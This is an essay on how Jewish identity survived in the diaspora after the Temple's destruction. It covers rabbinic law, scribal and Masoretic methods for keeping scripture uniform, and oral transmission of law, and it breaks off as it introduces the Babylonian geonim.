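# Text, law and ritual as portable identity in the Jewish diaspora

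## Jewish life before and after the loss of the Temple

The Jewish diaspora is the dispersion of Jews outside the land of Israel. Jews have traditionally called it exile (*galut* in Hebrew), a word that implies a loss and an expected return. Parts of the diaspora are older than the Roman empire, but its character changed in 70 CE, when a Roman army destroyed the Temple in Jerusalem, the centre of Jewish worship. From then until the State of Israel was founded in 1948, Jews had no common shrine and, apart from a few years of revolt in the 130s, no state in the land they regarded as theirs. They still remained a people, and many of them continued to expect a return.

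The usual explanation is rabbinic Judaism, the form of the religion that teachers called rabbis built after 70 around study, law and prayer. A Jew could practise it in Cologne as well as in Galilee. This explanation is at least partly right but a little too simple, because rabbis wrote nearly all the Jewish literature that survives from the first centuries after 70, and they seem to have taken much longer to win over other Jews than their own stories suggest.

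### What the Temple did, and what Jews already had without it

Hereditary priests offered sacrifices at the Temple every day on behalf of the whole people. Large numbers of pilgrims came for three festivals a year. Goodman (2018) points out in *Judaism Without a Temple* that Menander of Laodicea, a pagan orator, still used them as his best example of a festival crowd two centuries after the Temple's destruction. Adult Jewish men, including those in the diaspora, paid a yearly half-shekel towards the Temple's upkeep. After the war, Rome kept collecting the money but used it for the temple of Jupiter in Rome.

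The Temple was also a seat of law. Josephus, a Jewish priest who fought the Romans before joining their side and writing the main history of the war, listed guarding the laws, settling disputes and punishing the guilty among the priests' duties. The high priest chaired the Sanhedrin, the highest Jewish court, and priests regulated the calendar. All of this stopped in 70. In *The Emergence of Rabbinic Judaism*, Shaye Cohen writes that Jews in the land of Israel lost their recognised leaders, and Jews in the diaspora lost the centre that had held them together.

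But much of Jewish life had never depended on Jerusalem. Large communities lived in Alexandria, Antioch, Rome and Babylonia (roughly modern Iraq), many of them Greek-speaking, and most of their members probably saw the Temple rarely or never. They met in synagogues, which the rabbis did not invent and did not run until much later. In Judea too, people prayed daily, studied scripture and kept the Sabbath without a priest's help. Cohen thinks these practices had competed with the sacrifices for generations, so after the Romans destroyed the Temple in 70, it was natural to treat them as its equivalent.

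Anyone who knew the Bible also knew that the Jews had lost a Temple and been exiled before, and that the exile had ended. The Babylonians destroyed the First Temple in 586 BCE and deported many of the people of Judah. Within about seventy years, some of the exiles or their children had returned under Persian rule and built the Second Temple. My Jewish Learning's *Judaism after the Temple* traces the rabbis' later expectations to this sequence of destruction, exile and return.

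### Two revolts

The first revolt lasted from 66 to 70. According to Cohen, it left hundreds of thousands dead or enslaved, and the Romans confiscated land throughout the country. Josephus, who watched the end from the Roman camp, insisted that a soldier had set fire to the sanctuary against the wishes of the commander, Titus. He had good reason to flatter Titus, his patron. But if the fire was an accident, rebuilding was the obvious next step, as it was for the temple of Jupiter in Rome, which had burned down the year before. In the mid-90s Josephus was still describing the sacrifices in Jerusalem as if they continued.

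Goodman gives a political explanation for why no emperor of that time allowed the Temple to be rebuilt. Vespasian, the father of Titus, had taken power in 69, and he and his son used the victory over the Jews to justify their new dynasty. Neither could therefore treat the Temple's destruction as regrettable, and their successors had seen how well the site could be defended. In 130 Hadrian founded a Roman colony, Aelia Capitolina, where Jerusalem had stood.

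Two years later a second revolt broke out under a leader known as Bar Kokhba. The rebels struck coins with a picture of the Temple and the words "For Jerusalem". Rabbi Akiva, one of the most admired early rabbis, is supposed to have taken him for the Messiah, the king who would restore Israel. A colleague answered that grass would be growing out of Akiva's jaw before the Messiah came. Rome crushed the revolt in 135, ruined Judea and renamed the country Palestine. The rabbis regrouped in Galilee, in the north. In later stories, they portrayed the rebels of both wars as fools or sinners.

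After the Temple was destroyed in 70, many Jews, perhaps most, waited for it to be rebuilt and relied in the meantime on the practices they still had. It is unlikely that anyone at the time set out to design a portable Judaism.

### Yohanan ben Zakkai and Yavneh

Rabbinic tradition does have a founding scene, though, in which one man appears to plan the whole transition. The best-known version is in the tractate Gittin of the Babylonian Talmud, the largest of the rabbinic works; COJS's *Babylonian Talmud Gittin 56a-b* gives it in English. The Romans are besieging Jerusalem, and Jewish rebels inside have burned the food stores to force the people to fight. Yohanan ben Zakkai, a leading sage, secretly sends for his nephew, who leads the rebels, and asks for a way out. The nephew advises him to play dead. Two pupils carry him through the gate, and he greets Vespasian as king. Vespasian replies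 that this is a capital offence because he is not a king. At that moment a messenger arrives with news that Vespasian is the new emperor.

Vespasian grants him a wish. Yohanan asks for the town of Yavneh and its sages, for the family of Gamaliel (later the leading rabbinic house), and for doctors to treat a rabbi who had fasted for forty years to save the city. A later rabbi, Joseph or perhaps Akiva, complains that Yohanan should have asked for Jerusalem. The reply is that Yohanan feared that if he asked for too much, he would save nothing.

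Much of this cannot have happened as told. Vespasian halted his campaign when the emperor Nero died in 68, his legions proclaimed him emperor in July 69, and Titus besieged and took the city in 70. The siege lasted months, not the three years given in the story. Josephus also claimed to have made the same prophecy to Vespasian after his own surrender, and My Jewish Learning's *Surrendering to the Romans* presents the two episodes together. Josephus wrote within about a decade of the war, and the editors of the Talmud worked some centuries later. It seems more likely that his story was later attached to Yohanan than that both men made the same prophecy.

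The other versions cast more doubt on the story because they disagree about whether Yohanan asked for Yavneh at all. In Lamentations Rabbah, a rabbinic commentary from the land of Israel, he never does. He wants the Romans to leave the western gate open for a few hours so that people can get out, as The Jerusalem Post's *The indomitable spirit of the Jewish people* relates. In *The Road to Lydda*, Shoshan reads this version as a story about saving lives. In Avot de-Rabbi Natan, another rabbinic collection, Yohanan does ask for Yavneh, and explains that he will teach there, set up a house of prayer and keep all the commandments (the passage is translated in Sefaria's *Authority, Politics and Pluralism*). The more a version presents Yavneh as a center of rabbinic life, the more it resembles a later rabbinic account of the movement's own origins.

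Most historians accept a more modest account, in which a circle of sages worked at Yavneh in the decades after 70, some possibly from before Jerusalem fell, and the Gamaliel family came to lead it. Even this rests mainly on rabbinic writings, and The Forward's *Is Rabbinic Judaism Based on a Myth* argues that there is no objective evidence for Yavneh as the Talmud describes it.

A ruling attributed to Yohanan gives a better idea of what such a circle could do than the story of the coffin. When the New Year fell on a Sabbath, people had blown the ram's horn only in Jerusalem. Yohanan ruled that they could now blow it wherever there was a court. Rabbi Eliezer remembered the ruling as applying only to Yavneh, but his colleagues overruled him. Whoever was right, the accepted version allowed any town with a few judges to do what only Jerusalem had done before.

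### The books

The *Torah* is, strictly, the Five Books of Moses, Genesis to Deuteronomy, but the word can also mean all Jewish teaching. The *Oral Torah* is the teaching that, according to the rabbis, Moses received at Mount Sinai but did not write down, and that teachers passed on by word of mouth. *Halakhah* is Jewish law, which the rabbis drew from both the Five Books and the Oral Torah. It covers ritual, food, family, business and the courts.

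The *Mishnah* is the first rabbinic book. Rabbi Judah the Patriarch, a descendant of Gamaliel, probably edited it about 200 CE. It has sixty-three tractates in six divisions: agriculture, festivals, marriage, civil and criminal law, sacrifices, and ritual purity. It is an unusual law book because it records disagreements and often leaves them unresolved. In the first paragraph, for example, three authorities give different answers about how late in the evening a person may recite the Shema, the declaration that God is one.

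More than half of the Mishnah concerns the Temple, which had been gone for well over a century when it was compiled. Cohen offers three possible reasons. The rabbis may have been preparing for the Temple's return, they may have believed that studying the rules of sacrifice now counted as carrying them out, or they may have been imagining a better world than the one they lived in. The evidence does not settle which is right. In all three cases, students could carry on through study the Temple service that priests could no longer perform.

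Rabbis in Palestine and Babylonia then debated the Mishnah for some three centuries. A *Talmud* is the Mishnah together with those debates. The Palestinian Talmud took shape during the fourth century and into the fifth, and the Babylonian Talmud by about the sixth. The Babylonian Talmud became the more authoritative, and "the Talmud" alone usually refers to it.

Unlike the Mishnah, both Talmuds try hard to tie each law to a verse of scripture. According to a Talmudic saying, whatever a pupil will one day teach in front of his master was already revealed to Moses at Sinai. Although this leaves no room for new law if taken literally, in practice the rabbis changed a great deal, and the doctrine let them and those who followed them regard each change as something they had always had. This was a considerable advantage for people who repeatedly came under new rulers and entered new trades.

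### How soon did the rabbis lead?

The rabbis wrote books, but other Jews did not necessarily live by them. Gedaliah Alon, an Israeli historian of the first half of the twentieth century, held that after 70 leadership passed from priests to rabbis and Judaism became largely rabbinic. Costa, in *Some Remarks about Non-Rabbinic Judaism, Rabbinization, and Synagogal Judaism*, calls this the old model but says it still attracts scholars, particularly in Israel.

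The view that rabbis led Jewish society after the Temple's destruction rests mainly on rabbinic literature, which places them at its centre. It is also consistent with the disappearance from the record of rival parties such as the Sadducees and the Essenes, which had been prominent before the war. There is also evidence from outsiders for the power of the patriarch, the head of the house of Gamaliel. By the end of the second century, he was collecting taxes and appointing judges with Rome's acceptance. In the third century, the Christian scholar Origen described the patriarch as virtually a king of the Jews. Fourth-century emperors gave him senatorial rank and authority over every Jewish community in the empire.

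This last point is the strongest, because it does not depend on the rabbis' own testimony. But it concerns the patriarch, and Cohen argues that the office became less rabbinic as it became more powerful. Both Talmuds contain many stories of friction between the patriarch and the rabbis in the third century. The office and its powers ended about 425.

In the newer model, which Cohen, Seth Schwartz and Hayim Lapin have developed in different ways, the rabbis remained a small group for centuries. Much of the evidence is archaeological. Excavations have uncovered dozens of synagogues in the land of Israel from the late third to the seventh century, many with inscriptions naming donors and officers. The inscriptions seldom mention rabbis, and only as donors, never as officers. Several of the floors have a zodiac at the centre, arranged around the chariot of the sun, which it is hard to imagine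 a rabbi commissioning. One floor, in the Beisan valley south of the Sea of Galilee, does carry a long excerpt from the Palestinian Talmud about tithes, but it dates from the seventh century. Schwartz adds that the mostly Jewish towns of Tiberias, Sepphoris and Lydda had pagan coins and statues in the second and third centuries.

The rabbis' own writings also often suggest that their authority was limited. Costa notes that these writings mention few rabbis, that the title appears only after 70, and that almost all who held it lived in Palestine or Babylonia. He cites Catherine Hezser's finding that a rabbi's authority, as the Talmud portrays it, was informal and depended on other Jews accepting it. The Mishnah contains almost nothing about synagogues. It and later works contain many complaints about the *ammei ha'aretz*, "peoples of the land", who kept the Sabbath and much else but ignored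 rabbinic rules of purity and tithing.

The newer model is also disputed. Schwartz believes that Judaism in Palestine more or less collapsed after 135 and that many Jews took up the civic and religious life of Greco-Roman towns. Emmanuel Friedheim also finds evidence of Jews drawn to pagan worship, but he considers Schwartz's view exaggerated and interprets the same archaeology differently. Scholars even disagree about whether the Jewish parties really vanished. Goodman attributes their apparent disappearance to the sources: Christians stopped preserving Jewish books written after about 100, rabbis preserved only their own, and Josephus, writing decades after the war, still described Sadducees and Essenes in the present tense. Cohen replies that no source contains any hint of later organised sects, apart from Samaritans and Jewish Christians. If most Jews were not rabbinic, it is also unclear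 what kind of Judaism they practised, and Cohen once wrote that he did not know its nature.

The newer model still fits the first few centuries better, since the synagogue floors, unlike the rabbinic texts, were not edited by rabbis. Cohen dates the rabbis' victory to the seventh century at the earliest, after they had slowly gained control of schools and synagogues and absorbed many of their opponents. This fits the evidence better than any date near 70. It also means that for some five hundred years most Jews stayed Jewish without taking much notice of the Mishnah. Scripture, the Sabbath, the synagogue and local custom must have done most to sustain Jewish identity in that period. Rabbinic law can have played a large part only afterwards, though that later period is by far the longer.

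Not everyone remained Jewish. Tiberius Julius Alexander, nephew of the Jewish philosopher Philo, left Judaism for a career at the top of the Roman state. Descendants of King Herod appear in second-century inscriptions with no sign of a Jewish connection. An unknown number of humbler people must have assimilated into the mixed populations of Roman cities, where historians cannot trace them.

### A portable homeland

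The best-known image of this portable identity comes from the German poet Heinrich Heine, who was born a Jew and converted to Lutheranism in 1825. In his *Geständnisse* (*Confessions*, 1854), he wrote that the Jews had saved the Bible from the burning of the Second Temple and lugged it about throughout the Middle Ages like a *portatives Vaterland*, a portable fatherland. The remark comes in a passage praising Protestants, who in his telling found the book in the ghetto and gave it to the world. Heine meant the Bible, not the Talmud or law, which most medieval Jews with any schooling spent their time on.

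The use of the phrase "People of the Book" also changed. According to Kilcher's *„Volk des Buches“*, it comes from the Quran, and Jews adopted the name with some pride after others had given it to them.

In *Our Homeland, the Text* (1985), the literary critic George Steiner turned Heine's image into a theory: "The text is home; each commentary a return." (He quoted Heine's phrase as *das aufgeschriebene Vaterland*, the written-down fatherland, which is not the wording of the *Confessions*.) For Steiner, a Jew who reads and interprets is already where he belongs, and the Temple, as an attempt to fix the text in one building, may itself have been a mistake. He feared that a nation-state, with an army and the lies that states tell, would estrange Judaism from itself. But he acknowledged that although the text was how Jews survived exile, that survival "came within a breath of annihilation".

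Lionel Abel (1986) objected that no one can live in Steiner's homeland. An Orthodox Jew can call the Torah his home because he believes it is true and does not think of it as a text. A secular Jew can call Israel his home. Steiner wanted the book without the belief, and Abel could not see how a text could be a home to a reader who holds it to be untrue. The objection is fair, and it also has a historical basis, since the people who carried the book through the Middle Ages overwhelmingly believed it, obeyed it and brought up their children to do the same.

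The text alone does not explain how Jewish identity survived in the diaspora. A scroll needs a scribe to copy it, and a child needs years of teaching to read it. Laws need judges, and a fast day needs people in different countries to agree on the date. Each of these is a carrier, meaning any text, rule, rite or institution through which identity passes from one generation to the next. Each took money, time and obedience from people who often had little to spare. The image of the portable homeland leaves out which carriers preserved identity and what they required of people.

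### From 70 to 1948

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 70 | A Roman army under Titus destroys the Second Temple |
| 132–135 | Bar Kokhba leads a second revolt in Judea; Rome crushes it |
| c. 200 | Judah the Patriarch edits the Mishnah |
| 363 | The emperor Julian starts to rebuild the Temple, then dies on campaign |
| 4th–5th centuries | The Palestinian Talmud takes shape |
| c. 425 | The office of patriarch comes to an end |
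| 6th century | The Babylonian Talmud nears its final form |
| 7th century | Earliest likely date for rabbinic leadership of most Jews |
| 7th–10th centuries | Scholars called Masoretes fix the Hebrew text of the Bible in detail |
| 1240 | Christian clergy put the Talmud on trial in Paris; a mass burning of copies follows |
| 1492 | Spain expels its Jews |
| 1897 | Theodor Herzl convenes the first Zionist Congress in Basel |
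| 1941–1945 | Nazi Germany and its collaborators murder about six million Jews |
| 1948 | The State of Israel declares its independence |

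## How scribes kept the text of scripture the same

A Torah scroll is a handwritten copy of the Five Books of Moses on parchment. The standard text has 304,805 letters, with no vowel signs or punctuation. Until the fifteenth century every Bible had to be copied by hand, and communities in Yemen, Spain and the Rhineland seldom saw each other's books. Their scriptures could easily have diverged, but the texts stayed very similar, though not as similar as many people believe.

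### Writing and checking a scroll

The rules for scribes come partly from the Talmud and partly from scribes' own customs. Moses Maimonides, a jurist and philosopher in twelfth-century Egypt, organized them in his law code. Sefaria's *Mishneh Torah, Tefillin, Mezuzah and the Torah Scroll* reproduces them with a modern commentary. The scribe must write in black ink on the skin of a kosher animal, prepared for this purpose. He first marks lines on the parchment, because a scroll written without them is invalid.

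The scribe then copies from a written text in front of him. According to OU Torah's *Who May Write Sifrei Torah, Tefillin and Mezuzos?*, he may not write even one letter of a scroll without consulting such a text, although he may write from memory the short passages that Jews fix to their doorposts, since people know them so well. Spelling is the main danger, because Hebrew uses a few of its consonants to indicate vowels, but not consistently. Tigay (1999) gives the example of the name David, which sounds the same whether it is spelled with three letters or four. Scholars call the longer spelling "full" and the shorter one "defective". Someone who knows the whole Torah by heart can still get these spellings wrong, a worry that the notes to *Tefillin Mezuzah and Sefer Torah Chapter One* trace to the Talmud.

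The scribe leaves a gap the size of a small letter between words and a hair's breadth between letters. A line should hold about thirty letters because, Maimonides explains, the eye starts to wander if it is much longer. He treats these measurements as best practice, but a scroll is invalid if it has a missing, extra or misshapen letter, two letters that touch, or the wrong kind of paragraph break. (An "open" paragraph begins on a new line, a "closed" one after a gap in the same line.) Maimonides also insisted on every full and defective spelling. Farber (2026) relates in *Kosher Torah Text* that Maimonides gave a scroll with one wrong spelling no more holiness than a book for teaching children.

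Someone must check the finished scroll against an existing one before anybody uses it. Maimonides writes that whoever corrects a single letter counts as having written the whole scroll. If a mistake turns up later, the congregation may not read from the scroll until a scribe has corrected it. In *The Torah Scroll* (2023), Emanuel Tov, an expert on the Dead Sea Scrolls, explains that under the standard law a scribe may repair up to three mistakes in a column, but if a column has more than three, no one may ever use the scroll for public reading. According to the notes to *Tefillin Mezuzah and Sefer Torah Chapter 7*, the rule was partly about appearance, since a page full of corrections is ugly, and some authorities allowed repairs if most of the scroll was sound. But the rule also kept other scribes from using the worst copies as models.

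The last check is the public reading in the synagogue. Maimonides rules elsewhere in his code that a reader who gets even one letter wrong must go back and read it correctly, and in practice listeners who know the passage call out the correction. This protects the sound of the text much better than its spelling, because nobody can hear whether "David" is written with three Hebrew letters or four.

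### A stylised example

The Torah has about 300,000 letters. The other numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a scribe makes one slip in every 10,000 letters, so his copy has about 30 errors. The next scribe reproduces those and adds about 30 of his own, and after 40 successive copies there are about 1,200. If a proofreader catches 99 per cent of the new slips each time, only about 12 errors remain after 40 copies.

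Those 12 errors are hard to remove because the model a scribe copies from now contains them too. Scholars can find them by comparing scrolls from separate lines of copying. Suppose three communities start with the same perfect scroll and each makes 40 successive copies, proofreading each one but having no contact with the others. Each ends up with about 12 errors, mostly in different places. A scholar who compares the three scrolls and follows the majority will go wrong only where at least two have an error at the same letter. Any particular letter has about a 1 in 25,000 chance of being wrong in one scroll, so the chance that it is wrong in at least two is about 3 × (1/25,000)². Over the whole Torah, the expected number of remaining errors is 0.0015.

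| Method (40 successive copies) | Expected wrong letters |
|---|---|
| One line of copies, no checking | about 1,200 |
| One line, proofreader catches 99% of new slips | about 12 |
| Three independent lines, no checking, majority vote at the end | about 15 |
| Three independent lines, each proofread, majority vote at the end | about 0.0015 |

Three independent lines of careless copying are nearly as good as one line of careful copying. Dispersion made a common text difficult to keep, but it also produced independent lines of copies, and the text could be recovered by comparing them.

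Adopting the reading found in most scrolls can preserve an error, because scribes tend to slip at the same difficult places, and if two of three scrolls descend from one faulty copy, the majority repeats its mistakes. Having every scribe work from the same corrected master is safer, because errors then don't accumulate. Jews tried both methods. A Talmudic report describes three scrolls in the Temple court that disagreed, and the sages adopted whichever reading two of them shared. Tigay observes that the sages would hardly have needed to count scrolls if they had been sure which reading was right.

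### The Masoretes

The standard Hebrew text is called the *Masoretic Text* after the Masoretes, who lived in the land of Israel and Babylonia. They worked on codices (bound books), which can include the vowel signs and notes that a Torah scroll cannot.

The Masoretes' marginal notes, the *Masorah*, help scribes catch copying errors. A short note beside a word might record that its spelling occurs three times in the Bible, or nowhere else. A longer note at the top or bottom of the page lists the places. If a scribe has written the full form of a word and the note beside it gives the defective form, one of the two must be wrong. The Masoretes also counted verses and other features of whole books. A verse count can show that a scribe has dropped a verse, but not where, and it can't detect spelling errors.

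The notes only worked if someone understood them. Menachem Cohen, in *The Idea of the Sanctity of the Biblical Text*, describes how medieval craftsmen usually made these codices. One man copied the consonants from whatever book he had, and a second added the vowels and the Masorah, often from a different source. Where a note clashed with the word beside it, the second man generally corrected the word. But many of these men were technicians who did not look up the other places a note referred to, so they brought the text only part of the way towards the standard. Phillips writes that, as a rule, no two codices in the tradition of Tiberias, the leading Masoretic centre, have the same set of notes, even though the best of them are very uniform in spelling.

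### The Aleppo Codex and other models

The most famous master copy is the Aleppo Codex. Aaron ben Asher, the last great Masorete of Tiberias, checked and annotated it in the tenth century. Scribes in Jerusalem later corrected other books against it. Crusaders apparently captured it, and the Jews of Cairo ransomed it in 1099, according to *A New Ben Asher Manuscript*.

Maimonides complained of "great confusion" in the scrolls he had seen, so he took his list of paragraph breaks from a codex that Ben Asher had corrected many times, almost certainly the Aleppo Codex. He also used the codex to write his own scroll. He put the list in his law code so that scribes who never saw the codex could still follow its layout.

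Other scholars had no such book. Meir Halevi Abulafia, in thirteenth-century Spain, wrote that a man who wanted to produce a valid scroll would grope "like a blind man through a fog of controversy". He collected the oldest and most careful codices he could find and followed the majority, and scribes well beyond Spain used his work as a model. Yom Tov Lippmann Mühlhausen, who worked in central Europe around 1400, searched for a correct scroll and reported finding none.

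Farber traces how Jewish law relaxed its standards for a valid scroll through three generations of one family. Maimonides' father held that God had dictated even the small decorative crowns on the letters, and that a scroll with the wrong crowns was unfit. Maimonides agreed that the crowns went back to Moses but accepted scrolls without them, because the traditions about them had become hopelessly confused. His son Abraham applied the same reasoning to paragraph breaks. Under the strictest standard, many communities would presumably have had no scroll they were allowed to read.

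The codex eventually reached Aleppo in Syria. Most of its Torah section disappeared after anti-Jewish riots there in 1947. Ofer's *A Fragment of the Aleppo Codex* publishes one surviving scrap of Exodus, and scholars have reconstructed most of the missing consonants from other evidence. *Looking Under the Hood of a Torah Scroll*, from the podcast Nehemia's Wall, compares this reconstruction with a scroll from about the year 1000 and finds five chapters in which every letter matches, so a very good scribe with a very good model could evidently copy the text almost perfectly.

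### From Qumran to En-Gedi

The oldest biblical manuscripts are among the Dead Sea Scrolls, most of which come from caves at Qumran and date from before 70 CE. They show much more variety than later manuscripts. Menachem Cohen finds three main kinds of Hebrew text there: forerunners of the Masoretic Text, the kind behind the ancient Greek translation, and the kind the Samaritans adopted. Some differences are large. The Greek version of Jeremiah, for instance, is almost an eighth shorter than the Masoretic one. Even the Qumran scrolls that resemble the Masoretic Text seldom match it letter for letter, and their scribes made corrections according to taste.

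Tov notes that only the Masoretic type appears among the fragments from Masada, the last stronghold of the first revolt, and from the caves where Bar Kokhba's followers hid. The shift to this one type seems to have started before the Temple fell, and it was complete soon afterwards. Menachem Cohen convincingly explains its speed. Christians had taken over the Greek version and Samaritans had their own, so the rabbis had a motive to reject both, and anyone could recognise a text with whole sentences added or missing. Small spelling differences between Masoretic scrolls had no connection with a rival group and were much harder to notice, so they survived for another 1,500 years.

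Very few Hebrew biblical manuscripts survive from the centuries between Bar Kokhba and the Masoretes, so a charred scroll from En-Gedi, near the Dead Sea, attracted much attention. Archaeologists found it in 1970 in the ark of a synagogue that had burned down around 600. It crumbled when touched, but Seales, Parker and colleagues (2016), in *From damage to discovery via virtual unwrapping*, read it without opening it. They made a three-dimensional X-ray scan, used software to trace each rolled layer of skin, identified the ink by its greater density, and flattened the result into an image of a page, which contained the beginning of Leviticus.

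Radiocarbon tests date the scroll to about 210–390 CE, while Ada Yardeni argued from the handwriting that it dates to the first or second century. Eighteen lines of the first two chapters survive. Their consonants are identical to those of the Masoretic Text, and their paragraph breaks match. "In 2,000 years, this text has not changed," Tov, one of the researchers, said in The Times of Israel's *3D tech proves Hebrew Bible ‘unchanged for 2000 years’*.

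That is too strong, because eighteen lines of this length contain at most about 600 letters, or 0.2 per cent of the Torah. If a scroll differed from today's text in 300 letters, spread evenly, a sample of this size would still be more likely than not to contain none of the differences. The find is good evidence against a loose text like most of those at Qumran, but it cannot show whether the scroll matched today's text exactly or only very closely. It also suggests that the standard text spread further than the rabbis' authority, since the scroll belonged to a village synagogue at a time when, on the newer view of the period, rabbis had little control over synagogues.

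### How close to perfect?

The rabbis knew that they had lost some of the earlier scholars' knowledge of the Torah's exact spelling. According to a tradition in the Talmud (Kiddushin 30a), early scholars counted every letter of the Torah and found that the middle one was in the word *gachon*, "belly", in Leviticus 11:42. Rav Joseph, a Babylonian rabbi of the early fourth century, asked which half of the Torah that letter belonged to. When his colleagues suggested fetching a scroll and counting, he replied that the early scholars had been experts in full and defective spelling, "but we are not experts".

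In today's text, Tigay reports, the middle letter of the Torah is in Leviticus 8:28, 4,830 letters before the one the Talmud identifies. For the Talmud's letter to be the middle one, the text after it would need about 9,660 more letters than it has now, or the text before it would need that many fewer. That gap seems too large for spelling differences alone to explain, so the most likely explanation is that somebody miscounted. Menachem Cohen's *On the Number of Verses, Words and Letters in the Bible* shows that the Masoretes later recounted the verses and corrected the Talmud's middle verse, but repeated its middle letter and middle word.

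Rav Joseph's remark had legal consequences. Farber cites Aryeh Leib Gunzberg, an eighteenth-century rabbi, who concluded that no one could any longer fulfil the biblical command to write a Torah scroll, because no one knew the correct spellings. The Talmud also derives some laws from spellings that differ from those in current scrolls. For centuries, leading rabbis demanded that scribes change the spellings in their scrolls to match the Talmud's, but the scribes kept copying the text they had.

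Scribes' devotion to copying every letter usually preserved the text, but it could also preserve mistakes. Menachem Cohen's study of medieval manuscripts shows that Spanish scribes, who had experts to consult, came fairly close to the standard text, while German scribes often did not. The editors of the complete Bible printed at Soncino in Italy in 1488 followed German manuscripts. They employed proofreaders and were certain that no handwritten codex was as accurate. Cohen found that their edition differs from the model codices in tens of thousands of places, sometimes scores in a single chapter. Most of these differences came from old local traditions rather than misprints. Scribes had copied them faithfully because they believed that every letter was sacred and did not know that other Jews had different letters.

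Printing made Torah scrolls almost identical. Jacob ben Hayyim's edition, published in Venice in 1524–25, became the basis for later Bibles, and scribes everywhere began to copy scrolls from identical printed handbooks. A rabbi answering a question on Yeshiva.co writes that the only remaining differences are a handful of letters in Yemenite scrolls. These scrolls spell nine words differently from the standard edition, and Tigay points out that they agree with the Aleppo Codex in these places, so the Yemenites may well have the better text. *Accuracy of the Torah's Text* (2014) identifies another difference, a single letter in Deuteronomy 23:2 that varies between Ashkenazi and Sephardi scrolls (those of central and eastern European Jews, and of Jews with roots in Spain).

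If the popular claim means that the letters stayed identical, it is therefore roughly true of the last five centuries and false of the fifteen before them. For a community's identity, it probably mattered more that the words were the same. Most medieval variants were spelling differences that did not change the meaning, and a traveller from Worms would have recognised the weekly reading in Cairo. It also mattered that people trusted the text. Isaac Abarbanel, who left Spain in the expulsion of 1492, rejected an earlier scholar's suggestion that the scriptures had become confused during the Babylonian exile. "Our one consolation is that the Torah is with us in our exile," he wrote. He thought that if it was damaged, Jews would have nothing left to rely on.

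Even a perfectly copied text could be interpreted in more than one way. The Torah forbids cooking a kid in its mother's milk, but the consonants of "milk" also spell "fat", and a passage in the Talmud appeals to the traditional reading to decide between them. The Masoretes later recorded that reading with vowel signs. Vowel signs could not settle the meaning of "an eye for an eye", because nobody disputed the words. The rabbis ruled that it required the attacker to pay money.

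## How rabbinic law worked without a state or a high court

If "an eye for an eye" meant money, somebody had to set the sum and make the attacker pay it. After 70 the Jews had no supreme court that could settle the law for everyone, and usually no police. Judges in Babylonia accepted that only a judge ordained in the land of Israel could impose the Torah's fines or award most damages for injuring a person, and nobody could ordain a judge outside that land. The Babylonian academies worked around this limit by putting the attacker under a ban until he reached a settlement with his victim.

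Scholars decided much of Jewish law in the diaspora, but they relied on neighbours to enforce it and on foreign rulers to permit it.

### Learning the law by heart

Students first learned this law by repeating it aloud, and *mishnah* means "repetition". In Babylonia, a professional reciter called a *tanna* supplied the exact wording when scholars needed it. Some households apparently kept a reciter, and Amsler (2023), in *Late Antique Data Management*, compares these reciters to the expensive slaves who could recite all of Homer for a Roman master. According to Zlotnick's *Memory and the Integrity of the Oral Tradition*, the Mishnah is terse because adding even one word to each of its more than five thousand rulings would have seriously burdened students.

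The rabbis needed the reciters but did not want them deciding cases. The Talmud contains a saying that reciters "erode the world". Rava, a fourth-century Babylonian rabbi, explained that this meant only those who issued rulings. My Jewish Learning explains that memorising the law is not enough to apply it to complicated lives.

Scholars disagree about how far this oral culture went. Elman (1999), in *Orality and the Redaction of the Babylonian Talmud*, argued that the editors of the Talmud, a work of 2,711 folio pages, composed even its long chains of argument orally. He pointed out that the text hardly ever describes Babylonian sages writing. One of them listed writing among the skills a scholar should learn, along with slaughtering animals and circumcising boys. In the tenth century the head of an academy still boasted that most of its members knew nothing of books.

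Amsler replies that only two passages in the Babylonian Talmud forbid writing down oral teaching, and that one of them may apply only to the man who translated the Torah reading aloud in the synagogue. She thinks the Talmud's authors worked from written excerpts, as Greek and Roman compilers did. Different versions of the same Talmudic story usually look like deliberate rewriting, and a debate could have been lost when the memoriser who carried it from school to school died. Amsler is more persuasive about how the Talmud was composed, although she has to draw her comparisons from the Roman empire because so little survives from Babylonia.

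For Jews elsewhere, the important change was being able to get a written copy of the Talmud. Fishman's *Becoming the People of the Talmud* reports that by the eighth century scholars had written out the whole Babylonian Talmud from memory, at the request of Jews who lived far from the academies. The text, which the scholar Daniel Boyarin calls a travelling homeland, could then reach them without a reciter.

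### The oven of Akhnai

A judge who consulted the Talmud for a ruling would often find a dispute instead. The Mishnah gives two reasons for recording opinions that lost. A later court might want to rely on a rejected opinion, and if a man insisted that his teacher had taught him a different rule, his colleagues could show him that the sages had considered and rejected it.

The best-known story about a losing opinion, which Posen Library's *Oven of Akhnai* gives in full, concerns a clay oven that has been cut into rings with sand put between them. Rabbi Eliezer holds that it is no longer a complete vessel and so cannot become ritually impure. The other rabbis hold that it can. When Eliezer runs out of arguments, he says that a carob tree will prove him right, and the tree jumps a hundred cubits. His colleagues answer that one does not bring proof from a carob tree. A stream then flows backwards,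 and the walls of the study house start to fall, until Rabbi Joshua tells them not to interfere. Finally, a voice from heaven announces that Eliezer is right about the law in every case.

Joshua quotes Deuteronomy: "It is not in heaven." A later rabbi explains that God gave the Torah at Sinai and wrote in it that one must follow the majority, so the rabbis no longer heed heavenly voices. The prophet Elijah reports that God laughed and said, "My children have triumphed over Me."

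Both quotations mean something different in their original context. In Deuteronomy, Moses assures the Israelites that the commandment is within their reach. In Exodus, God warns them not to follow a majority into doing wrong, and the rabbis took their rule from the last few words of that verse. In the story, the rabbis therefore use the same power they are defending, since they decide what the verses mean.

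In the story's second half, the rabbis burn everything Eliezer had declared pure and put him under a ban. His pupil Akiva dresses in black to break the news, and when Eliezer weeps, a third of the world's olives, wheat and barley is ruined. Gamaliel, the head of the court, survives a storm at sea by pleading that he acted only to stop disputes from multiplying in Israel, but he dies later, after Eliezer prays. The scholar Jeffrey Rubenstein, quoted in My Jewish Learning's *Bava Metzia 59*, concludes that God accepts majority rule in the story, but not as an excuse for causing pain. That seems right, because the Talmud tells the story during a discussion of hurtful speech.

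The story leaves out a practical problem of running a diaspora. A majority can only outvote a minority if both belong to the same body. Once there was no longer a patriarch, no assembly could plausibly vote on behalf of Jews everywhere.

### A marriage in M'sila

From about the seventh century to the eleventh, the closest thing to a high court was a pair of academies in Iraq, Sura and Pumbedita, each headed by a *gaon* (plural *geonim*). Communities as far apart as Spain and Iran sent the geonim questions, and the written answer to such a question is called a *responsum*.

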